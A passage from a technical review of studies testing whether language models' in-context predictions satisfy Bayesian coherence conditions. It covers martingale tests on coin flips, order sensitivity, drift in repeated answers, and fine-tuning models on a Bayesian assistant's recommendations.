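The log-loss argument also does not cover the further training that most public models receive. A common method rewards good answers while penalizing departures from the original model. Fan derives the best possible result of this training, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to

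original probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This looks like Bayes' rule with the reward in place of the likelihood, but a reward need not be evidence. If a model originally gives heads and tails 0.5 each, and the reward for answering "heads" is higher by β, the new probability of "heads" is 0.73, whatever the coin is like.

A martingale test can still be useful when the prior is unknown, because it compares a model's predictions only with one another. The small networks suggest three possible causes of a failure: order-dependent patterns in the training text, prompts that are rare in that text, or training that stopped between two coherent solutions. If order-dependent patterns are the cause, telling the model that the flips are independent might reduce the drift, but there is no obvious reason this would help a network that had not finished learning.

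## Martingale tests on pretrained models with synthetic data

In their 2024 study, Falck and colleagues told the models at the start of every prompt that the data were independent, but the models' predictions still drifted in many of the experiments. Later work on martingale tests of language models builds on this study. Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old.

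In their drug trial, which has fifty patients on each medicine, the company must decide halfway through whether to stop early. It uses a model to fill in the missing patients, then calculates how much better the new medicine does on average. If adding generated patients shifts this forecast, the decision will depend on how many the model generates. The company also wants to know whether enrolling fifty more real patients, which is expensive, would settle the question. The spread of results across the trials completed by the model should indicate this, if it shrinks at the right rate as real data come in.

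### Coins, bell curves and a made-up disease

Falck and colleagues used three kinds of artificial data for which they knew the true distribution:

- coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, with a probability of 1 of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
- numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1, written to one decimal place;
- short records of patients with a novel disease, half of whom have a fever. The disease affects 70 per cent of patients with a fever and 30 per cent of the rest.

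The prompt described the distribution but did not give the unknown quantity, such as the coin's bias. For the coins and bell curves, it then listed n = 20, 50 or 100 real observations. The model continued the list with either n/2 or 2n observations of its own, and the researchers collected 200 of these sample paths for each setting. As a check, they replaced the digits with unrelated words, such as "tiger" for 1 and "hedgehog" for 0, and found no important difference.

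The researchers shuffled the real observations before generating each path, so the results are averages over many orders. They also had to keep the models from distinguishing real data from invented data. GPT-4 was available only through a chat interface, which labels each piece of text as the user's or the model's. They therefore requested one observation at a time and pasted it into the user's message before requesting the next.

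### Three statistics

The first statistic compares the two halves of each path. For coin flips, it is the share of 1s in the first half minus the share in the second half, averaged over all paths. If the model satisfies the next-observation condition, the expected value is zero. A negative value means 1s become more common later in the paths. For the bell-curve data, Falck and colleagues also ran the comparison on the squares of the numbers, which can reveal a change in spread even if the mean stays the same.

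The second statistic measures patterns between neighbouring items. For coin flips, it compares how often a 1 comes directly after a 1 with how often a 1 comes k places after a 1. In an exchangeable sequence, the two are equally likely. The sticky chain, which repeats its last item with probability 0.9, has 1s in two neighbouring places 45 per cent of the time and in places two apart 41 per cent of the time, so it would score 0.04 for k = 2. The first statistic can miss this pattern because the overall share of 1s need not change along the path.

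The third statistic measures uncertainty. Each path yields an estimate of the unknown quantity, such as the share of 1s among the invented flips. The statistic is the interquartile range of these estimates, the width of the interval that holds the middle half of them. With n real flips and paths of length n/2, a Bayesian's interquartile range is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so it halves when n goes from 25 to 100.

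Even an exact Bayesian would rarely score zero on the first two statistics, because a finite set of paths is noisy. Falck and colleagues therefore simulated a reference Bayesian model 300 times and took the interval that contained 95 per cent of its scores. A language model fails if its score lies outside that interval. For coins, the reference model had a uniform prior, but the choice hardly matters with enough data, because most priors then lead to nearly the same posterior (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). In one coin setting, a prior that strongly favoured 0s moved the interval by only about 0.0001. Falck and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a failing model probably departs from every "reasonable" Bayesian model of the data, not only the one they simulated.

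### Results by setting

| Data | Real items | Invented items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50 | 25 | most models pass; GPT-4 fails for biases of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin | 50 | 100 | failures are more frequent |
| Coin | 100 | 1,000 | Llama 2 and Mistral drift strongly towards 1 |
| Bell curve, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly fails |
| Fever and disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two reported, both fail |

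The smallest version of GPT-3 also did badly on short paths of coin flips. Models often passed on short paths drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. GPT-3.5 passed with a mean of −1, but this is less impressive because the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian who accepted this would generate numbers with a variance slightly above 1, since she would also be unsure of the mean.

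Falck and colleagues checked the third statistic with a fair coin and short paths. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few real flips. A strong prior close to the true bias would not explain that overconfidence, because it would have kept the spread small with more data too, and the spread was then too large. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it.

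Passing on short paths is weak evidence that a model meets the condition. With 200 paths of 25 flips, chance can move the first statistic by about 0.03 in either direction, so the test would usually miss a change of two percentage points in the share of 1s between the halves. With paths of 100 flips, chance can move it by only about 0.014, and the test would usually catch the same change. Some of the extra failures on long paths may therefore occur because the test is more sensitive there.

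Falck and colleagues give another reason for caution about long paths. If a model has a small probability p of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the probability of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 1 per cent, this is 22 per cent for a path of 25 flips and 63 per cent for a path of 100. They regard some failure on long paths as inevitable in any approximate system, so they kept most paths short and discarded outliers before computing the statistics.

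The researchers also suspect that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, contributes to the failures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models in the study, and they generally did worst. The largest GPT-3, which resembles GPT-3.5 in most other respects, did better. But the comparison covers only a few commercial models, whose training differed in ways that outsiders cannot check. The researchers also trained the smallest GPT-3 on data similar to the test data, using 10,000 separately generated sequences of coin flips with biases drawn at random. It came closer to the martingale property but still failed some checks.

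### What a failure establishes

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. But their first two statistics jointly test whether a model updates coherently and whether it treats the list as exchangeable. Token probabilities automatically satisfy the fixed-event condition, so if we read them as credences about the next symbols in a text, the failures must come from how the models treat the list.

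Suppose a predictor treats a list of 0s and 1s as fair coin flips but allows, at every item, a 0.1 per cent chance that the list will turn into an endless row of 1s. It gives the next item a probability just over 0.5 of being 1, and the thousandth item about 0.82, because by then the list has probably turned. If it generates a thousand items, the share of 1s rises along the sequence, much as it did for Llama 2 and Mistral. Yet this predictor conditionalizes perfectly, and its expectation is not absurd for text from the internet, where lists do break off and characters do repeat. Falck and colleagues used the same calculation for lapses, and the outputs are the same whether we call the switch an error or a hypothesis about the text.

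Their answer is that the prompt rules out such hypotheses because it describes the flips as independent and identically distributed. A Bayesian who believed the prompt would give no weight to the hypothesis that the list turns into 1s. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt that the models took this description into account. They told models that a coin landed heads a stated percentage of the time, then measured the probability the models assigned to heads. Models without instruction tuning mostly gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent, regardless of the stated figure. The stated figure had more effect on instruction-tuned models, chiefly when it was close to 0 or 100. GPT-3.5's variance of 0.71 could be another case of a model not using information in its prompt.

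However, some failures cannot come from reasonable suspicions about the text. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on transformers they had trained on bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The order of the examples carries no information in these tasks. A standard Bayesian strategy, Thompson sampling, chooses each option with the posterior probability that it is the best. The transformers failed the tests even when their decisions closely tracked this strategy. Their choices changed when the researchers rearranged the past results or replaced them with others that carried the same information. Their choices also shifted, on average, after the transformers had extended the record with their own predictions. Making the networks insensitive to order did not remove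 the violations. Because these networks were not trained on internet text, imperfect learning is the likelier cause.

### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply to Falck and colleagues by proposing a different measure. In the June 2026 version, which differs substantially from the July 2025 version, they accept that language models violate exchangeability and measure how much the violations increase log loss.

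Let a Bayesian and a model predict the same sequence one item at a time. If the data come from the distribution that the Bayesian assumes, then

expected extra loss of the model = sum over all steps of KL(Bayesian's prediction, model's prediction),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After one head, for example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives another head a probability of 2/3. A model that says 0.6 loses an extra 0.014 bits on average at that step. Chlon and colleagues call a model Bayes-competitive if these extra losses stay small, whether or not it obeys the identities that an exact Bayesian would.

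They then work out how much of the loss comes from order. Independent flips have no natural order, but a transformer has to read them in some order, and its prediction may depend on which. Averaging the predictions over all the orders gives a second predictor, which is insensitive to order. The loss splits exactly in two:

average loss from using one order = loss of the averaged predictor + order-averaging gain.

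The gain is never negative, and it is zero only if the order makes no difference to the prediction. Suppose the correct probability is 0.6, and a model predicts 0.7 when it reads the examples in one order and 0.5 when it reads them in another. The average is correct, so all of the excess log loss is due to order, but this difference of twenty percentage points adds only about 0.031 bits.

Conversely, Chlon and colleagues prove that a small average loss limits a model's sensitivity to order, but the limit is loose. At a loss of 0.02 bits, their inequality still allows typical differences of up to about 17 percentage points between two orders.

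### Results for Qwen2.5

Chlon and colleagues measured the extra loss in two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-weight version and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-weight version. For sequences of four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The researchers first mixed each prediction with 1 per cent of a uniform distribution, so that no outcome could have a probability near zero and incur a very large penalty.

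A forecaster who says 0.58 when the right answer is 0.50 also loses 0.02 bits. The smaller model's average error on coins was about four percentage points. An error of that size is tolerable if one only needs to forecast the next flip. But after 256 flips, a Bayesian's remaining uncertainty about the coin's bias has a standard deviation of at most about three percentage points, so the model's typical error is at least as large as the uncertainty that a martingale posterior is supposed to measure.

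Most of the loss on coins seems to come from order. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the predictions over many orders, the divergence from the Bayesian fell to 0.0022 bits for the smaller model and 0.0010 for the larger. (They measured it in the opposite direction this time, which makes little difference for predictions so close together.)

To find the source of the order sensitivity, they changed the position information given to the smaller model without changing its weights. When every example appeared to start from the same position, the variance of the predictions across orders fell to about a twentieth of its original value. The loss rose slightly, so the model was getting some use from positions even where order meant nothing. In a second task, where the first example determined the answer, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Position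 helps a model predict text, and a model trained on text still uses it to some extent when predicting a list of coin flips.

Outside coin flips, the benefit of averaging over input orders varies a good deal. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, averaging over sixteen orders of the worked examples reduced the loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats and left accuracy almost unchanged. On questions with retrieved passages, averaging over the order of the passages reduced the loss by about 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but only about a tenth as much for Llama-3.1-8B.

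### Comparison with a predictor that only counts

A small distance from a Bayesian means little if a simpler predictor comes just as close. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a plug-in predictor, which uses the frequencies so far as probabilities. After three heads and no tails, it gives heads a probability of 1, while a Bayesian still gives tails some probability.

Averaged over orders, the models were closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the plug-in predictor, by 0.13 to 0.15 bits after four coin flips and by 0.76 to 0.86 bits after four items from a set of four symbols. After 256 items this difference had almost vanished, because the two predictors agree by then. We therefore cannot use the figures of 0.020 and 0.011 bits to determine which predictor the models resemble.

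The plug-in predictor is a weak baseline on short sequences because it assigns zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred. With 1 added to every count, it describes the models about as well as the Bayesian reference does. Chlon and colleagues point out that adding 1 is itself Bayesian, because it gives the same forecasts as a uniform prior. So the coin comparison supports the claim that the models assign some probability to unseen outcomes, as both a Bayesian and many rules of thumb would.

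Their regression test is more informative. The models received pairs of numbers with a noisy linear relation and predicted the next number. The plug-in predictor used the best-fitting line and a fixed amount of noise. The Bayesian forecast has the same centre but is wider, because it includes uncertainty about the line, and it widens further for inputs far from the data. With four to sixteen pairs, the Qwen models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the plug-in one in 86 to 95 per cent of cases, and their widths tended to vary with the Bayesian widths.

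Chlon and colleagues argue only that a model can forecast the next item nearly as well as a Bayesian. They concede that the models are not exact Bayesians, and they say their results do not show that transformers contain literal posterior distributions or that order effects are harmless.

That claim is of little use to the drug company. The predictor that assigns a 0.1 per cent chance to an endless row of 1s loses at most about 0.0014 bits per flip on real coin flips, much less than either Qwen model. Yet when it generates a thousand flips of its own, its probability of 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Log loss on real data puts almost no weight on the strange contexts that a model can create for itself, and a company that uses a model to fill in missing patients relies on its predictions in those contexts.

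### Models that forget old flips

Gupta and colleagues judge in-context learning more favourably, based on simpler experiments that do not address exchangeability. They gave models up to a hundred coin flips and compared the predictions with the true bias. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but a hundred did not fully correct them. To see how the models updated, they then used a coin whose bias was 0.75 for the first fifty flips and 0.25 for the next fifty.

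An ordinary Bayesian who assumes a constant bias adapts slowly, because she gives the first fifty flips as much weight as the rest. The models adapted faster. Gupta and colleagues described them with a rule that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip:

heads count = γ × old heads count + 1 if the flip is heads,

and likewise for tails. The prediction is the heads count divided by the sum of the two counts. With γ = 1, this is the usual Bayesian update. With γ = 0.88, a flip ten places back counts for about 28 per cent as much as the latest one. With γ = 0.47, it counts for almost nothing.

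| Model | γ before instruction tuning | γ after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Instruction tuning shortened memory in two models and lengthened it in the third, so these figures are mixed evidence for the suspicion that tuning makes models less Bayesian.

A predictor that followed this rule exactly would satisfy the next-observation condition. For example, with counts of 3 heads and 2 tails and γ = 0.88, the predicted probability of heads is 0.6. It becomes 3.64/5.4 = 0.674 after a head or 2.64/5.4 = 0.489 after a tail, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.674 + 0.4 × 0.489 = 0.6. The rule is sensitive to order, but the first two statistics have an expected value of zero.

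The third statistic would detect this rule, because the rule retains only a limited number of flips and so its uncertainty stops shrinking however much real data it receives. Sequences sampled from the rule itself would eventually settle into unbroken runs of heads or of tails. The slow shrinkage that Falck and colleagues saw in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 could have a similar cause, though nobody fitted this rule to either model.

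Forgetting can be reasonable, because a Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also give recent flips more weight. In this experiment, the coin did change. Gupta and colleagues describe the behaviour as a local Bayesian update. It suits many of the lists people write, such as a football team's results, but is a poor way to learn from the patients in a trial.

### Newer models

Later coin experiments use newer or larger models but do not repeat the martingale test. Samanta and colleagues tracked the predictions of seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, across a hundred flips. The predictions generally moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1.

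Either error would cause drift if a model continued the list itself. Suppose 70 of 100 flips were heads and the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to heads on the next flip. It will add heads more often than they appear in the data, which will raise its next prediction further. If it assigns 0.6 instead, its predictions will move towards 0.5.

A more innocent explanation for the larger models' behaviour is that they were trained to give the answer most likely to be right. Samanta and colleagues asked each model to predict the next flip by choosing heads or tails, and Wagner and Abend argued that a model trained this way should put nearly all its probability on the likelier side. Small models could also give visibly different predictions when the flips arrived one message at a time instead of all at once.

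*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) extends coin prompts to models as recent as Qwen3.8-27B. Its prompts state that the probability of heads is unknown but fixed and that tosses are independent given that probability, which leaves less room for misreading than the wording used by Falck and colleagues. Kim and colleagues apply the martingale condition to a model's repeated answers to a single question, so there is no list of outside observations to misread.

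### Using invented data

Sample paths can still be useful when a model slightly violates the martingale property. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) use them to predict whether a model can do a task, assuming that the model is exchangeable or close to it. Their method has the model extend a set of worked examples with examples of its own, then compares its loss on real held-out examples with its loss on data it generated. If the loss is much higher on the real examples, the model probably can't do the task.

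At every threshold tested, this method was better than guessing at distinguishing two tasks that Llama 2 could do (judging whether a film review is positive and sorting news by topic) from two on which the model did little better than chance. The model generated only ten examples each time, so drift had little room to build up. The method also needs only a rough comparison of losses, whereas estimating a drug's effect requires more precision.

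The same problem arises when social scientists use language models to simulate survey respondents. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, considers a researcher who generates respondents one after another in a single prompt. Later answers can reasonably depend on earlier ones, because each respondent is evidence about the population. But before the model has generated anyone, its forecast for the 200th respondent should equal its forecast for the 20th. If support for a policy drifts upward as the list grows, the survey's result will depend on how many people the researcher simulates.

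Madden advises researchers to generate each respondent in a fresh prompt that contains no earlier simulated answers. This prevents the drift but removes the information that sample paths carry about the model's uncertainty. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, about 60 per cent of a thousand independent draws will be "yes", with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, even if the model has almost no information about the population. Madden warns that samples generated by a model can give intervals that are too narrow, and recommends checking simulated answers against real ones for each group of interest.

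## Repeated answers to one question, and training that reduces drift

A model that extends a list of coin flips may misjudge what kind of list it is. Kim and colleagues look for drift in a setting where the model writes every item itself. They have it answer the same multiple-choice question a hundred times, with all its earlier answers in context. The model gets no feedback on whether its answers are right, so the growing list gives it no new information about the question.

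Kim and colleagues can calculate the exact probability of each answer letter from the model's token scores at every step, because there are only four or five possible answers, whereas Falck and colleagues had to work from samples. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on three sets of questions: CommonsenseQA, on everyday knowledge; AI2-ARC, limited to questions that simple retrieval programs fail; and TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of the MMLU exam.

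### Following the answers step by step

Llama is told to first assign a probability to each option and then write 100 letters, one per line, drawing each at random from those probabilities and ignoring the letters it has already written.

Kim and colleagues then compare the model's prediction for the next line with its prediction for a line further on. Suppose a question has two options and the model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first line. On the second line it gives A 0.7 if the first letter was A and 0.3 if it was B. The probability of A on the second line is therefore

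0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

A has lost 0.24 and B has gained 0.24, so the total change is 0.48. The researchers use this total as their main measure of distance and repeat the analysis with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For lines further ahead, there are too many possible paths to add up, so they have the model write several continuations and average its final predictions.

They summarize the distances in two ways. The first averages the drift over several distances ahead, starting from lists that already contain zero to eight answers. The second measures the drift ten answers ahead after skipping a chosen number of answers at the start, which shows how quickly the drift fades.

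On a CommonsenseQA question, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B also drifted early and then settled. The 32B model showed the same pattern when it wrote repeated worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. Kim and colleagues compared those solutions by the similarity of the model's internal representations. They liken the early phase to the burn-in of a Markov chain simulation, whose first samples statisticians discard, and treat the settled distribution as the model's true belief.

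However, an average can level off even when the martingale condition fails. For example, the average prediction for the sticky chain settles at 0.5, yet at every step the next item and the one after it still have different probabilities. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the condition to hold. Their distance measures are stricter because they compare predictions separately for each starting list, though only for lists that the model was especially likely to write.

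They tentatively attribute the settling to feedback. If the model is nearly certain, the list repeats one letter, and if it is unsure, the list is mixed. In either case the list summarizes how variable the model's answers are, and its predictions stop changing once the list is long enough. This is plausible, but it requires the model to use its earlier answers, which the prompt forbids.

### Seed answers and a penalty on drift

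The first remedy is answer seeding. Kim and colleagues asked the question normally in separate contexts, then placed one or five of the resulting answers at the start of the list. This reduced the drift in every model they tested.

The second remedy is fine-tuning. The model writes several continuations of a list, and the researchers average its predictions at two points, both within the next six answers. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two averages, which is smallest when the earlier prediction matches the later one. The researchers hold the later prediction fixed during each training step, so training moves the earlier prediction towards it. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such predictions is at most ε, no answer's probability can differ by more than √(ε/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a difference of at most ten percentage points.

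The training lists came from only 20 CommonsenseQA questions for Llama and 12 for OLMo, but drift also decreased on the other two question sets. Fine-tuning reduced drift more than seeding did, and combining them reduced it most.

The table gives Llama's accuracy and then its calibration error, for which lower is better. Kim and colleagues compute this error by sorting the answers into fifteen bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers.

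| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked once | 61.2%, 0.246 | 80.5%, 0.125 | 78.0%, 0.107 |
| List without seeds | 46.0%, 0.176 | 62.6%, 0.162 | 50.0%, 0.127 |
| List with five seeds | 61.2%, 0.128 | 80.7%, 0.126 | 78.0%, 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2%, 0.157 | 80.5%, 0.085 | 77.0%, 0.067 |

Fine-tuning, run with five seeds, kept accuracy close to accuracy when the question is asked the ordinary way, and lowered calibration error on all three datasets. OLMo-3-7B's calibration error also fell on all three, but by less, from 0.335 to 0.299 on TinyMMLU and from 0.194 to 0.192 on AI2-ARC.

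Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence does not guarantee calibration, because less drift did not always mean lower calibration error. Five seeds reduced Llama's drift on CommonsenseQA but raised its calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. OLMo's lowest calibration error on TinyMMLU, 0.094, came from the original model without seeds, which drifted more and chose the right answer only 44 per cent of the time.

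Some of the improvement may have little to do with coherence. When Llama answered the TinyMMLU questions once, its average log loss was 5.49, whereas equal probability on all four options would give 1.39. Its loss was so high because it put almost no probability on the correct option when it was wrong. With five seeds, the list reduced the loss to 1.07. Any method that makes extreme probabilities more moderate would help here, as a varied list does. Kim and colleagues compare their lists only with the ordinary question, not with simpler ways of making a model's probabilities less extreme.

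### The question or the list

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 on one line and will, on average, give it 0.66 on the next. If each line's probability is a credence about the correct answer, the model is like the weather forecaster who knows she will change her mind. But each is also the probability that a letter appears at that position in a list, and, as with the coin flips, coherence does not require the first item of a list to have the same distribution as the tenth.

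Someone whose credence in A is 0.7 might be given either of two tasks. If her task is to write independent samples from her credences, each line is A with probability 0.7, whatever came before. If her task is to write the answer she takes to be correct, and she picks A with probability 0.7 and then sticks to her pick, the second line is A with probability 1 after an A and 0 after a B. Both lists satisfy the next-observation condition, because the overall probability of A on the second line in the second task is also 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. So even a perfect score on the test doesn't show whether the letters are samples from credences or repetitions of one chosen answer.

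*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) builds a similar distinction into artificial training data. Some questions have a fixed answer, while others get a new random answer each time they appear. A marker identifies which kind each question is. A model that has learned the difference should treat an earlier answer in its context as evidence when the answer is fixed and ignore it when the answer is random. Kim and colleagues take questions with fixed answers and tell the model to list its answers as if they were random draws. A model that followed this instruction completely would be a constant predictor, with no drift. Its martingale posterior would be a single point, so a long list would add no information beyond its first line.

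Uncertainty about which of these two tasks applies would not cause drift either, since both lists are exchangeable and so is any mixture of them. Drift requires something that depends on position, such as a habit of starting with the best answer and adding variety afterwards. The instructions may encourage this. The prompt for OLMo includes a ban on repeating patterns such as ABAB and an instruction to start again if one appears. Independent draws sometimes produce such patterns by chance, so a model that avoids them has to make later letters depend on earlier ones.

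The accuracy figures also suggest that writing a list distorts Llama's answers. Without seeds, the most frequent letter was correct for only half of the CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 78 per cent when Llama answered once. If the settled distribution were Llama's true belief, Llama would know far less than its ordinary answers suggest. Distortion is more probable, but the figures don't show whether it starts on the first line or builds up.

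Seeding repairs this by putting answers from the ordinary prompt into the list. It probably also changes the average final distribution, since the rise in accuracy from 50 to 78 per cent is hard to explain otherwise. Kim and colleagues argue from the law of total expectation that the average stays the same, but that would follow only if the seeds were drawn from the model's own predictions for the list, and they come from a different prompt.

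Asking again in conversation can change a model's answer. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024), accuracy fell from about 70 to 45 per cent after the follow-up "Are you sure?", and the model often began its new response with an apology. The follow-up contains no facts about the subject, but people tend to write it when they suspect a mistake, so a model could take it as a hint that its answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues' lists contain no such hint.

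A direct test would stop the list after ten letters and ask the model, in ordinary words, how probable each option is. Repeating this over many lists would show whether each option's average probability had moved from its starting value. If it had not, the drift would be only in the lists. Kim and colleagues did not run this test, so their results establish that the lists models write drift and that training can reduce this, but not whether the models' probability estimates for the options also drift.

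### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

The drift penalty rewards steady answers but doesn't train a model to learn from evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task that does provide evidence. A simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends one, then learns which flight the user preferred. This repeats for five rounds, with three new flights each time. The model's accuracy after each round is the share of correct recommendations it makes on 100 other sets of flights.

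Each user has a fixed preference for each of four features, on a five-point scale from strongly liking low values to strongly liking high ones. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything, which is few enough for exact conditionalization. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts with equal credence in all 624, eliminates those who would not have made the observed choice, and rescales its credence in the rest. It then recommends the flight that scores highest on the average of the remaining users' preferences.

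The Bayesian Assistant was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Human participants rose from 39 to 47 per cent. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 per cent, little better than guessing, and did not improve even with thirty rounds. Its recommendations hardly improved even when Qiu and colleagues gave it the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user, so a failure to update does not fully explain its poor performance.

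Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 five-round conversations, using two methods. In oracle teaching, the assistant in the conversations always recommended the flight the user would choose. In Bayesian teaching, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds, both before training and after each kind of teaching.

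| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37, 61, 76 | 37, 53, 66 | 54, 61, 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38, 62, 75 | 41, 56, 65 | 59, 63, 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37, 53, 68 | 36, 48, 59 | 43, 66, 69 |

The models trained only on flights. Hotels have different features but the same underlying structure, so the transfer there is fairly close. The improvement on shopping is more impressive because that task uses descriptions of real products and has too many possible preferences for an exact Bayesian calculation. Models trained on shopping itself still did better, scoring 81 to 84 per cent.

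Models learn more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from users' true choices. By the log-loss argument, a model trained on the true choices should also end up predicting like a Bayesian, given enough data and capacity. But in the first round the true choice depends on preferences that nothing in the conversation reveals, so it is a noisy signal, while the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation depends only on evidence the model has also seen. More training examples brought no significant improvement, so a shortage of data may not fully explain the difference.

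Qiu and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Mistakes do not help in themselves, since Gemma reached only 45 per cent accuracy when 40 per cent of the oracle's recommendations contained random errors. The method also does not depend on the teacher having the right prior. A Bayesian Assistant that started with Gemma's own prior produced a model with 71 per cent accuracy, and one that started with roughly the opposite prior still produced a model with 66 per cent.

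Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The fine-tuned models improved over the rounds, whereas the original models began well, probably because most people like cheap flights, and then did not improve. The Bayesian-taught models outperformed their teacher, the Bayesian Assistant. It permanently eliminates any set of preferences that conflicts with one choice, so a single careless click can eliminate the user's true preferences. The models had learned a version of the rule that tolerates such errors better.

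None of this training teaches a model to output credences. Suppose a Bayesian has a credence of 0.6 that the user prefers the cheaper of two flights, and the next round will reveal whether that is true. The best recommendation now is the cheaper flight, so a student model that copies the Bayesian's recommendations perfectly gives that flight a token probability of 1. After the next round that probability will be 1 or 0, with an average of 0.6. The student's token probabilities would therefore fail the fixed-event condition if read as credences about the user's preference, even though the Bayesian it copies conditionalizes perfectly.

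A model's stated beliefs about the user may not improve along with its recommendations. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and applied the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule to the ratings. After Bayesian teaching, the accuracy of the resulting choices rose from 48 to 72 per cent for Gemma and from 47 to 72 for Llama, but only from 34 to 36 for Qwen, even though Qwen's own recommendations had improved.

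### Beliefs inside the trained models

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether these models represent beliefs about the user and act on them, working mainly with the Gemma models from Qiu and colleagues. The Bayesian-taught model made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84 per cent of the time, and the oracle-taught model did so 69 per cent of the time. The order of the rounds should not matter when the user's preferences are fixed, and shuffling the first four made no significant difference to either model.

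When the Bayesian-taught model chose differently from the Bayesian Assistant, it usually picked the Assistant's second choice. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the Assistant's than the oracle-taught model's did (0.61 against 0.30).

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs inside the networks using linear probes, simple formulas fitted to estimate the Bayesian Assistant's credences from a network's internal activity. After four rounds, the estimates from the Bayesian-taught model had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.25 from the correct credences, compared with 0.40 for the oracle-taught model. A uniform guess would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

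A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also altered the network's activity. They averaged the activity from 500 conversations that pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for long flights, and blended this average into the activity during a new conversation. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the Bayesian Assistant's would have and stayed the same otherwise. A model that ignored the alteration would score 0.50. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the oracle-taught model 0.52. Inserting the Bayesian-taught model's activity into the oracle-taught model raised the oracle-taught model's score only to 0.61, so the two models differ in how they use beliefs as well as in the beliefs themselves.

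The title's claim rests on a further comparison, in which Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the beliefs recovered by the probes into the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule. For the Bayesian-taught model, agreement with the Assistant rose only from 84 to 86 per cent, so that model was already making nearly the best use of those beliefs. For the oracle-taught model, agreement rose from 69 to 78 per cent.

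They also tested whether the model revises a running belief after each round or gathers all the evidence when it needs to make a recommendation. Both methods give the same posterior. Restricting the flow of information to suit a running belief reduced agreement from 84 to 56 per cent, while restricting it to suit a single calculation at the end reduced it to 68 per cent. The smaller drop suggests that the model mostly uses the single calculation. If so, its beliefs after the third and fourth rounds fit together because it computes both from overlapping evidence, not because it revises the earlier belief to produce the later one.

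Altering the beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, whose stated beliefs also had not improved. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this only on the flight task, so it is not known whether the better hotel and shopping recommendations rely on the same kind of internal beliefs.

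## Whether shifts in stated beliefs can be predicted in advance

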